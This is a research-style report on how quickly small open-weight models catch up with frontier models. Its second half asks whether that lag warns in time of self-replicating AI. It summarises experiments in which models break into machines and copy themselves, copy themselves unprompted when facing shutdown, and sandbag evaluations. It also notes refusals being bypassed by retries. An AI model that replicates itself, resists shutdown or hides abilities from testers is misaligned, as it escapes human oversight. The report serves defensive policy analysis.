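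The rule assumes that the large model is as dense as the best small ones, which often isn't true. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of its time but not among the densest, because developers can rarely afford to optimise the training of a very large model fully. If a 400-billion-parameter model is half as dense as the best small models, it is equivalent to a 200-billion-parameter model of their density, and the wait falls from 14 months to ten.

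### Checking the rule against past cases

The table compares the rule's predictions with how long small models took to match a particular larger model's score. The scores and dates in the two GPT-4 rows come from Epoch AI, whose data list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

| Larger model | First small model to match it | Test | Predicted months | Actual months |
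|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Phi-3 Medium (14B), April 2024 | GPQA Diamond | 24.5 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | LMArena | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| KAT-Dev-72B-Exp, Oct 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 5.0 | about 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Feb 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 13.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Feb 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, Aug 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | at most 5.9 |

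In four of the five cases, the small model took less than three fifths of the predicted time. The exception is KAT-Dev-72B-Exp, which its developer built specifically for coding agents. However, the table can't include long waits that haven't ended. For example, no small model has matched Kimi K3's 68.5 percent on DeepSWE in the four months since Moonshot published its weights.

Ornith-1.0-35B is a useful case because it started from an existing model. Alibaba (2026) released Qwen3.5-397B on 16 February, and Willison wrote about Ornith-1.0 on 29 June, so at most 4.4 months passed between the two releases. ornith-ai lists the 35B model at 64.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Qwen3.5-397B at 53.5 percent. Under the rule, an 11-fold reduction in size should take about 12 months. For it to take 4.4 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score would have to halve every five or six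 weeks.

Most of the projection's error probably comes from further training, which density estimates from base models don't capture. Qwen3.5-35B, which is the same size as Ornith and from the same generation as the 397B model, scores 41.4 on this test. Ornith scores 23 points higher, and DeepReinforce's further training accounts for most or all of that gain.

Qwen's 397B model was also easier to beat than its size suggests, because Qwen hadn't trained it in the same way for terminal work. Comparing the 35B Ornith model with DeepReinforce's 397B version would be a fairer test of size. The 35B model still trailed Qwen's 397B model on SWE-bench Verified (75.6 to 76.4) and NL2Repo-Bench (34.6 to 36.8).

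Both models are mixture-of-experts designs, so perhaps the rule should count only the parameters active for each token. But for a drop from 17 billion active parameters to 3 billion, the rule still predicts almost nine months, twice the real figure. The estimates of 14 and 23 months are therefore better treated as cautious than as likely for matching one agentic score.

### Why estimates of falling compute differ

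Related studies estimate how much the computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they count different kinds of computation.

| What falls at a fixed capability | Period | Reduction per year | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2023 to 2025 | 11-fold | 3.5 |
| Training compute, from pretraining results | 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 7.6 |
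| Training compute, from scores of finished models | 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 |
| Price of running a test | 2024 to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 |

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others. It covers pretraining only, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and most other later improvements. The 16- to 60-fold range comes from comparing finished models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index with estimates of their training compute. Distillation raises those scores, but the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to build the teacher. Developers may also have prepared some of the newer models more for the tests.

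The higher estimates are also unstable. The same method gives yearly reductions ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the score level, because some trend lines cover only a few months. Progress also looks faster when the first model to reach a score level came from an unusually inefficient training run. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B may be examples, but leaving them out lowers the upper estimate only from 57-fold to 44-fold, so they don't explain most of the disagreement.

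Running costs provide another set of estimates. *Densing Law of LLMs* reports that the price per token of GPT-3.5-level output fell 267-fold in 20 months, but newer models often produce far more tokens per answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole test and found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms. They have little data on agentic work, with only 21 price points for SWE-bench Verified and too few open-weight models to fit a separate trend.

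A fall in training compute doesn't shrink a model by the same factor. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so if a developer cuts both in the same proportion, a 16-fold saving in compute reduces the parameters only fourfold. At that rate, an 11-fold reduction in size would take 21 months, even longer than the density rule predicts for Ornith.

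Developers can also spend the same compute training a smaller model on more data. If they halve the parameters and double the data, the model's density can double. This may explain why *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the other results. It used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tasks, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, while the limit for mathematics kept rising.

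Extra data can reduce a model's loss only so far, though. In the loss formula, more training tokens shrink the second term towards zero, but the first term, aN^(−α), stays the same for a given number of parameters. Beyond some point, a model small enough for a gaming card needs better methods rather than more text to keep improving. Xiao and colleagues argue that such methods can increase α, which would lower the first term.

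### How much extra memory would help

Card memory has contributed very little to progress so far. NVIDIA's top gaming cards had 24 GB from 2020 and 32 GB from 2025, an increase of 0.42 doublings. Under the density rule, density rises by that much in about a month and a half. It would have doubled more than seven times between February 2023 and April 2025, so the larger card supplied about a twentieth of the combined gain, measured in doublings.

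Xiao and colleagues combined their trend with improvements in chips and estimated that the effective size of the models a chip of a given price can run doubles every 88 days. Their estimate relies on computing power, which doubles about every two years for the same price. But memory is the tighter limit on fitting a model on a gaming card, and at the pace of 2020 to 2025 it would take about ten years to double.

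The next increase in consumer card memory could be slow too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Suppliers have shifted most of their production to data centers, and new factories will add meaningful capacity only in 2027 and 2028. SK hynix's leadership, which runs one of the three main suppliers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Even if NVIDIA released a 48 GB gaming card next year, the upgrade would equal only two months of progress under the density rule.

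Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 saved much more memory, equal to two doublings, or seven months. Home users already have most of that saving. Training a model in 4-bit form, as Thinking Machines Lab did with most of Inkling 2 Mini, doesn't make the file much smaller than an ordinary 4-bit version. Going from 4 bits to 2 would add only one doubling and would probably reduce accuracy far more.

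Computers with large shared memory offer a bigger jump in model size. Matsuoka notes that heavy quantization can fit GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on such workstation-class machines. Owning one removes much of the size lag. These machines fall outside the gaming-card rule, and the memory shortage will probably raise their prices too.

### Facts, reasoning and long runs

The density rule, which treats ability as one thing that developers can keep packing into fewer parameters, doesn't seem to hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts they had to recall rather than work out, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. Across 100 open-weight models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The density rule predicted 1.29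 points. Researchers who re-ran the analysis in several ways got the same result, but they also found many ambiguous questions and unreliable size estimates for closed models.

Earlier research cited by Li suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model can hold roughly 7 to 14 GB of facts, and a 2.4-trillion-parameter model almost ninety times as much. Better training can improve which facts the smaller model stores, but it can't make them all fit. A large model's advantage on obscure facts should therefore last much longer than its advantage at programming.

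Reasoning seems easier to fit into a small model. Looped models such as Inkling 2 Mini can do more computation with the same weights, which helps with long inputs but not with factual recall. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that larger models can still solve harder reasoning problems, but that each added parameter helps less than the one before. Those diminishing returns could be another reason small models catch up sooner than the density rule predicts.

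Ornith's successor shows both patterns. In ornith-ai's *Ornith 1.5 35B*, the small model beats Qwen3.5-397B on every coding test listed, including DeepSWE, where it scores 22 percent to the larger model's 1 percent. But it trails by 3.1 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, by 14.9 with them, and by 11 on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online. Search tools evidently didn't make up for the smaller model's weaknesses. Knowing more may help a model decide what to search for, but the gap could also come from training that focused on programming.

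Long tasks take up memory that the rule doesn't account for. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 6.6 GB more for 400,000 tokens than for 200,000, enough to hold nearly 12 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each. Matsuoka considers compression of this cache already close to its theoretical limit. If matching future frontier models requires keeping more and more of a run in memory, the largest model that fits on a card will get smaller. A scaffold can delay this by summarising earlier steps, but the summary may leave out a detail the model needs later.

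### When today's frontier scores might arrive

Few published forecasts give dates for consumer cards. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that small models lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held, small models would match GPT-5, released that month, between February and August 2026. In late February, Qwen3.5-27B matched the score of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on the Artificial Analysis index. That result fits the early end of the range, although GPT-5 scored higher with more reasoning.

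Doubleword's half-joking forecast that the open-weight lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 failed, since Raschka's count that day was still 93 days.

Around the end of 2025, the analysis behind the 16- to 60-fold estimates predicted that training compute would fall a further 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. Under the square-root relation above, that interval means parameter counts would halve as slowly as every 24 months or as quickly as about every three. Going from 2.4 trillion parameters to 27 billion would then take anywhere from 20 months to almost 13 years, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

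Matsuoka projected in July 2026 that matching the previous frontier through distillation and reinforcement learning on open models would cost about $5 million by 2030, while a new frontier training run would cost $18 billion to $38 billion. If catching up becomes that cheap, many more companies could afford to try. The projection doesn't cover when models with such abilities will fit on a gaming card.

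For agentic work, it makes more sense to extend agentic scores. On DeepSWE, small models have to get from Inkling 2 Mini's 48.2 percent to the 79.0 that Muse Wonder Full reached in October 2026. Adding the usual six-month lag to October gives April 2027, but small models are already more than seven months behind GPT-5.5's 70 percent. Another approach extends the odds of success, since a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line. If the odds grow g-fold each year, the wait in months is

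t = 12 × ln(target odds / current odds) / ln(g)

To go from 48.2 percent to 79.0 percent, small models need to increase their odds about fourfold, from 0.93 to 3.76. The table starts at Inkling 2 Mini's release and uses three growth rates. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives the middle rate, based on a trend fitted to 14 SWE-bench Verified results between October 2024 and July 2026.

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth in odds per year | Reaches 70 percent | Reaches 79 percent |
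|---|---|---|---|
| Small models on DeepSWE, April to November 2026 | 22-fold | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| Best models on SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026 | 5.8-fold | May 2027 | September 2027 |
| Small models on DeepSWE, August to November 2026 | 2.5-fold | November 2027 | June 2028 |

None of these rates is very reliable. The fastest includes Qwen's jump from 13.3 to 42.2 percent, part of which may have come from preparing for a newly published test. The slowest depends on a six-point difference between two companies' models, which could be mostly noise. The middle rate comes from an older benchmark with flawed tasks and leaked answers. At that rate, small models would reach 79 percent in September 2027, about 11 months behind Muse Wonder Full.

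The range of spring 2027 to mid-2028 therefore covers all three rates and the simple six-month lag, and the second half of 2027 seems most likely. Even at the fastest rate, small models won't match GPT-5.5's 70 percent until March 2027, more than ten months after its release, so the average lag could rise above six months even if small models keep improving quickly.

On harder tests, the wait could be longer. ornith-ai lists Ornith-1.5-35B at 5.1 percent on Frontier-Bench, a newer coding test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* puts the best scores on Frontier-Bench and SWE-bench Pro at 43 to 64 percent. If the odds of success grow 5.8-fold a year, even going from 5.1 to 43 percent would take 18 months. The wait could be longer still for work that depends on obscure facts, since newer small models have shown almost no gain in how many such facts they can store.

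## Whether the lag gives warning of self-replicating AI

Governments and companies could use the lag to prepare for an ability that frontier models have and models on home computers don't yet. For self-replication, the lag alone probably won't give them enough time. When researchers tested for this ability in spring 2026, a model that fits on a gaming card succeeded in a third of its attempts. By the time they published the results, anyone could download that model.

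### Why the hardware matters

A self-replicating AI system would copy itself to other computers and keep running without human control. It would need a copy of a model's weights, paid or stolen access to computers, and some way to survive attempts to shut it down. In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR found no decisive barrier to such systems reaching a large scale. METR argued that they could pay for computers with money from crimes such as fraud, and that authorities would struggle to find them all.

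Where a model can run determines who can stop an unauthorised copy of it. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) cites estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some frontier models. A model that large needs a data center, where the developer or the owner of the servers can notice the copy and switch it off. Qwen3.8-27B can run on a home computer with a good gaming card, and no company knows where all those computers are or what they are running.

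Even cheaper devices can run a small model, though very slowly. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced less than half a token per second, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that speed, a task that takes about 44 minutes on a fast gaming card would take more than two and a half days.

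Even large networks of cheap devices have little computing power. The Kimwolf malware hijacked more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center chips. Computers with large gaming cards are much rarer, but each can run a small model on its own at a useful speed. On either kind of hardware, the main danger is that nobody could easily remove all the copies.

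### What the tests have found

AISI's RepliBench benchmark divides self-replication into separate tasks, such as obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

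Full attempts would succeed far less often than single stages, because a 60 percent chance at each of four stages gives only about a 13 percent chance overall. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents, and AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside a test. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, tested whether copies could persist and replicate on different kinds of computer, and found that models had trouble keeping track of information over long runs.

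In spring 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether models could break into a test machine and start a working copy of themselves there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports more than 1,000 of these experiments. The table combines its figures for the two Qwen3.5 models with figures for the other three from the website Live in the Future.

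| Model | Fits on gaming cards | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | yes | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | no | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | yes | 0% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model. Their scores measure how well they can spread a model, and they could not have escaped from their developers' servers this way. The figures for the two Qwen3.5 models exclude runs in which the model refused. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of its 124 runs and made a working copy in 9 of the other 47. The 35-billion-parameter model never succeeded in 25 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

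Qwen3.6-27B came out two and a half months after Opus 4.6, so the lag at a success rate of 33 percent is at least that long. It could be longer, because an older frontier model that Palisade didn't test may have reached that rate first. Opus 4.6 had a big lead at higher success rates. The study predates Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini.

Anthropic's October results are less favorable to small models. Researchers told each model to spread to all eight machines in a simulated network, where the machines imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached every machine in four of five trials, according to Nolan. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Even a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

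The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic made the break-in easy, but getting a model to run on an imitation Android device may be harder than starting one on another server. Both studies show that small models are close to completing the sequence in a favorable test, but not that one could keep spreading on the internet, where owners repair their machines and companies watch for attacks.

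In these experiments the researchers told the models to spread. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) instead tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to when they were short of resources or faced shutdown. Some models replicated in every run. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 90 percent of runs under standard conditions, but in only 20 percent when told not to use more of the computer cluster. AISI has found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This finding is less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can tell it to replicate and train away its refusals.

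### The warning argument and its weak points

The case for treating the lag as a warning rests on four premises:

1. Frontier models become able to replicate before small models do.
2. Tests detect the ability in frontier models soon after it appears.
3. Small models gain the ability only after the usual lag.
4. The time that remains is long enough to act.

Frontier models will probably be able to self-replicate before models that run on consumer graphics cards can. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that dangerous abilities first appear in models from the developers that spend most on computing, and spread to others as training becomes more efficient. Palisade's results also show a clear lead for Opus 4.6. However, a small model trained specifically to replicate could shorten the lag a lot. AISI found that small open models trained specifically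 to persuade people could rival larger and more expensive ones, and the same might be true of replication. Such training would need examples of successful attempts, though, and those are easiest to get from a stronger model.

Evaluators can easily be late to detect that a frontier model can replicate itself. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't give them as much computation as possible and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. Better scaffolds also appear after a model's release. In late 2024, the best ones from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent compared with a basic scaffold. A frontier model could therefore fail a replication test at release and be able to pass it months later with the same weights.

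Anthropic's experiments show another way this could happen. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones, a gain that testing a single copy would not reveal.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, but such a search can't catch a model that doesn't write down its intention. Evaluators can detect dangerous abilities more reliably by training a copy of the model to do as well as it can on the dangerous task, and by repeating the test as scaffolds improve. They need the developer's cooperation to do this with a closed model, and they have to keep paying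 to test models that are no longer new.

The usual lag may also be the wrong number for this ability. A replicator doesn't need a frontier model's success rate, because it can keep trying. What matters is how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before someone removes it:

copies per copy = attempts × chance of success

The number of copies grows if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. That takes two attempts per copy at a success rate of 81 percent, four at 33 percent, and six at 19 percent. If attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, a small model that scores far below the frontier on a test could still spread. However, success rates would be much lower against real machines than against deliberately weak ones, and frequent failures leave more evidence for defenders to find.

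Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to when small models will reach that point. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses an earlier experiment at Fudan University, in which Qwen2.5-72B made a running copy of itself in 90 percent of trials. METR had measured that model's time horizon at about five minutes. A weak model could do the Fudan task because it only required a copy on a separate file system, with no break-in. Size can also mislead. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often in Palisade's tests than an older Qwen model with over four times as many parameters.

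The best approach is to test small models for replication directly, instead of inferring their ability from programming scores. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, proposes tracking future open-weight models with one such experiment, in which full attacks succeeded about 37 percent of the time overall. Researchers at CleverHans, a university research group, have built a self-spreading agent around a model that runs on a single graphics processor, so such tests don't require a frontier model.

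Some replicators wouldn't need a small model. One that rented servers could run a large open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so only the open-weight lag would apply. One that used a closed model through its developer's paid service would have no lag. But in both cases a company can check who is paying and cut off access. The lag to consumer cards matters because, once it has passed, a replicator could run without depending on any such company.

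### How much usable warning is left

Whether the remaining time is long enough can be worked out with a simple formula:

usable warning = lag − time to detect − time to respond

The lag and the detection time both start when the frontier model is released. Detection ends when the people who have to act learn of the result, and the response ends when their defenses are in place. If the lag minus the detection and response times is zero, the defenses are ready on the day the first capable small model comes out. If it is negative, the small model comes out before the defenses are ready.

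The next table assumes that detection takes one month at best and four if it is slow. For comparison, AISI published its test results for GLM-5.2 within two months of the model's release, while its RepliBench results from summer 2025 took about four months to appear. The table also assumes that the response takes three months if companies have a plan ready and twelve if it requires new rules or the replacement of insecure devices. These response times are guesses, and changing one by a month would change the corresponding results by a month.

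| Time to detect | Time to respond | Warning with a 6-month lag | Warning with a 12-month lag | Warning with an 18-month lag | Lag at which warning reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | −1 month | 5 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | −7 months | −1 month | 5 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | −10 months | −4 months | 2 months | 16 months |

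The lag averages six months on public agentic benchmarks. Epoch's general index put a small Qwen model about twelve months behind in April, and eighteen months would be unusually long for a recent model. A six-month lag leaves time to spare only if detection is fast and a response is already prepared. New rules wouldn't be ready even with a twelve-month lag, so governments that want to use the lag would have to agree on most of the response before a test shows that frontier models can self-replicate.

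Developers can lengthen the window by testing models before release. If a developer reports the ability two months before release, the time to detect is minus two months. With a six-month lag and a three-month response, that leaves five months instead of two. Anthropic gave defenders this kind of early notice of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. If a developer holds back a model without reporting what it can do, outsiders have no reason to start preparing.

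Anthropic's October study shows how late detection can use up even a long lag. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 on the replication test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, so Opus 4.6 might already have been able to pass the test when it came out in February. In that case the full lag would be almost 11 months, but more than eight had passed when the study appeared. That left less than three months, which is slightly too short even for the prepared response in the table.

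Palisade's study gave no warning of self-replication at a success rate of 33 percent, because it reported the results for Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B together. RepliBench scores, which had been rising for two years, were an earlier but vaguer sign, because they couldn't show when a model would complete the whole replication sequence.

Defenders would still have some time after a capable small model came out. Someone would have to set it loose, or it would have to start spreading on its own, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double only every few days. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, it would grow from one to two million, the size of Kimwolf, in about nine weeks, assuming nobody interfered and the replicator never ran out of easy targets. But once it was spreading, defenders would have to find and clean infected devices as well as protect the rest,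 which is harder than securing them all in advance.

### Who plans around the lag, and who doubts it

AISI treats the lag in cybersecurity as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. It considers the present window of 4 to 7 months short. Small models would usually take a few months longer to catch up. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

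When the window ends, costs are also lower and safeguards weaker. AISI estimates that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, a few more attempts got around the refusal.

The idea of using a delay in this way predates the recent tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared holding back model weights to keeping a software flaw secret until the affected companies have released a fix. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that using it to prepare is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Toner's argument is about misuse by people, but it applies at least as well to replication.

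Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out the most explicit plan of any developer. The company would first give selected defenders access to a new model on its own servers, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. It would then let approved users fine-tune the hosted model, open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Until the weights were published, the company could monitor how people used the model and withdraw access.

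These stages can be very short. When Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, it offered the model only on its own servers and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. A week may be enough to finish a test, but hardly anyone could secure a large network in that time. Inkling 2 Small is far too large for a gaming card, and the case for a longer delay would be stronger for a model that fits on one and has the same dangerous abilities.

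Before publishing the first Inkling models, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether they would add risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests and found no significant new danger in the areas it tested. This check is sensible for one release, but if every developer compares its model with the latest one available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The comparison can also miss the risk particular to small models. A model for gaming cards that only equals GLM-5.2 at replication adds no new ability, but it can run in far more places. Thinking Machines also considers whether a release makes a harmful ability easier to use, which is the more important test here.

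Others think the threat is overstated. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons to doubt that today's models could spread in the real world. But a test meant as a warning has to be easier than reality, because a test that only a working replicator could pass would give warning too late. An easy test will sometimes give false alarms, which matters if each one leads to expensive measures.

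Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf malware infected two million devices without running an AI model on them, so security companies have some relevant experience. An AI replicator would be new in that it could work out how to use a device it had never encountered, whereas ordinary malware depends on what its programmers prepared. It would also be slower and easier to notice, because a model's weights take up many gigabytes.

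### What governments and developers could do in time

Stanciuc reports from Anthropic's study that home devices rarely send each other files this large, so internet providers could detect the transfers and isolate infected customers. To act quickly, providers would need to agree in advance on what to look for and when they may cut someone off. This would work less well if the replicator downloaded its weights from a public site, as thousands of ordinary users do every day.

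Cloud companies can check the identity of customers who rent powerful machines, and payment companies can block stolen money. These measures wouldn't stop a self-replicating AI from running on hijacked home computers, but they would make it harder for the AI to grow by renting better hardware. Device makers could fix known flaws and stop selling products without password protection. These fixes would take longer to spread because many owners of cheap TV boxes will never update them, so the work needs to start before a test gives warning.

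Developers of closed models could run replication tests before release and tell government evaluators immediately if a model succeeds. Developers of small open-weight models could run the same tests on versions trained not to refuse, using good scaffolds and several generations of copies. If a model could replicate itself, the developer could delay releasing the weights to give defenders time to prepare. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, which Thinking Machines is studying, seems less promising for replication than for biology, because much of what a replicator needs is the ordinary skill at installing and running software that makes an agent useful.

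Governments could fund regular tests of small models and decide beforehand which results would trigger which responses. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter release conditions for more capable open-weight models, and partnerships for safety institutes and security agencies to share what they learn. Such conditions would need broad international support, though, because most record-setting small models come from developers in China and a single release makes the weights available everywhere.

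Stronger controls would take great effort to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points to the decades of inspections, diplomacy and even military confrontation needed to limit nuclear weapons. Those weapons require scarce enriched uranium, whereas anyone can buy a gaming card. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a complementary approach that reduces the harm an ability does once it has spread. For replication, that favors measures such as securing devices and having internet providers practise working together. These measures would also help against ordinary botnets, so governments can justify starting on them without waiting for a test to show that a small model can replicate.
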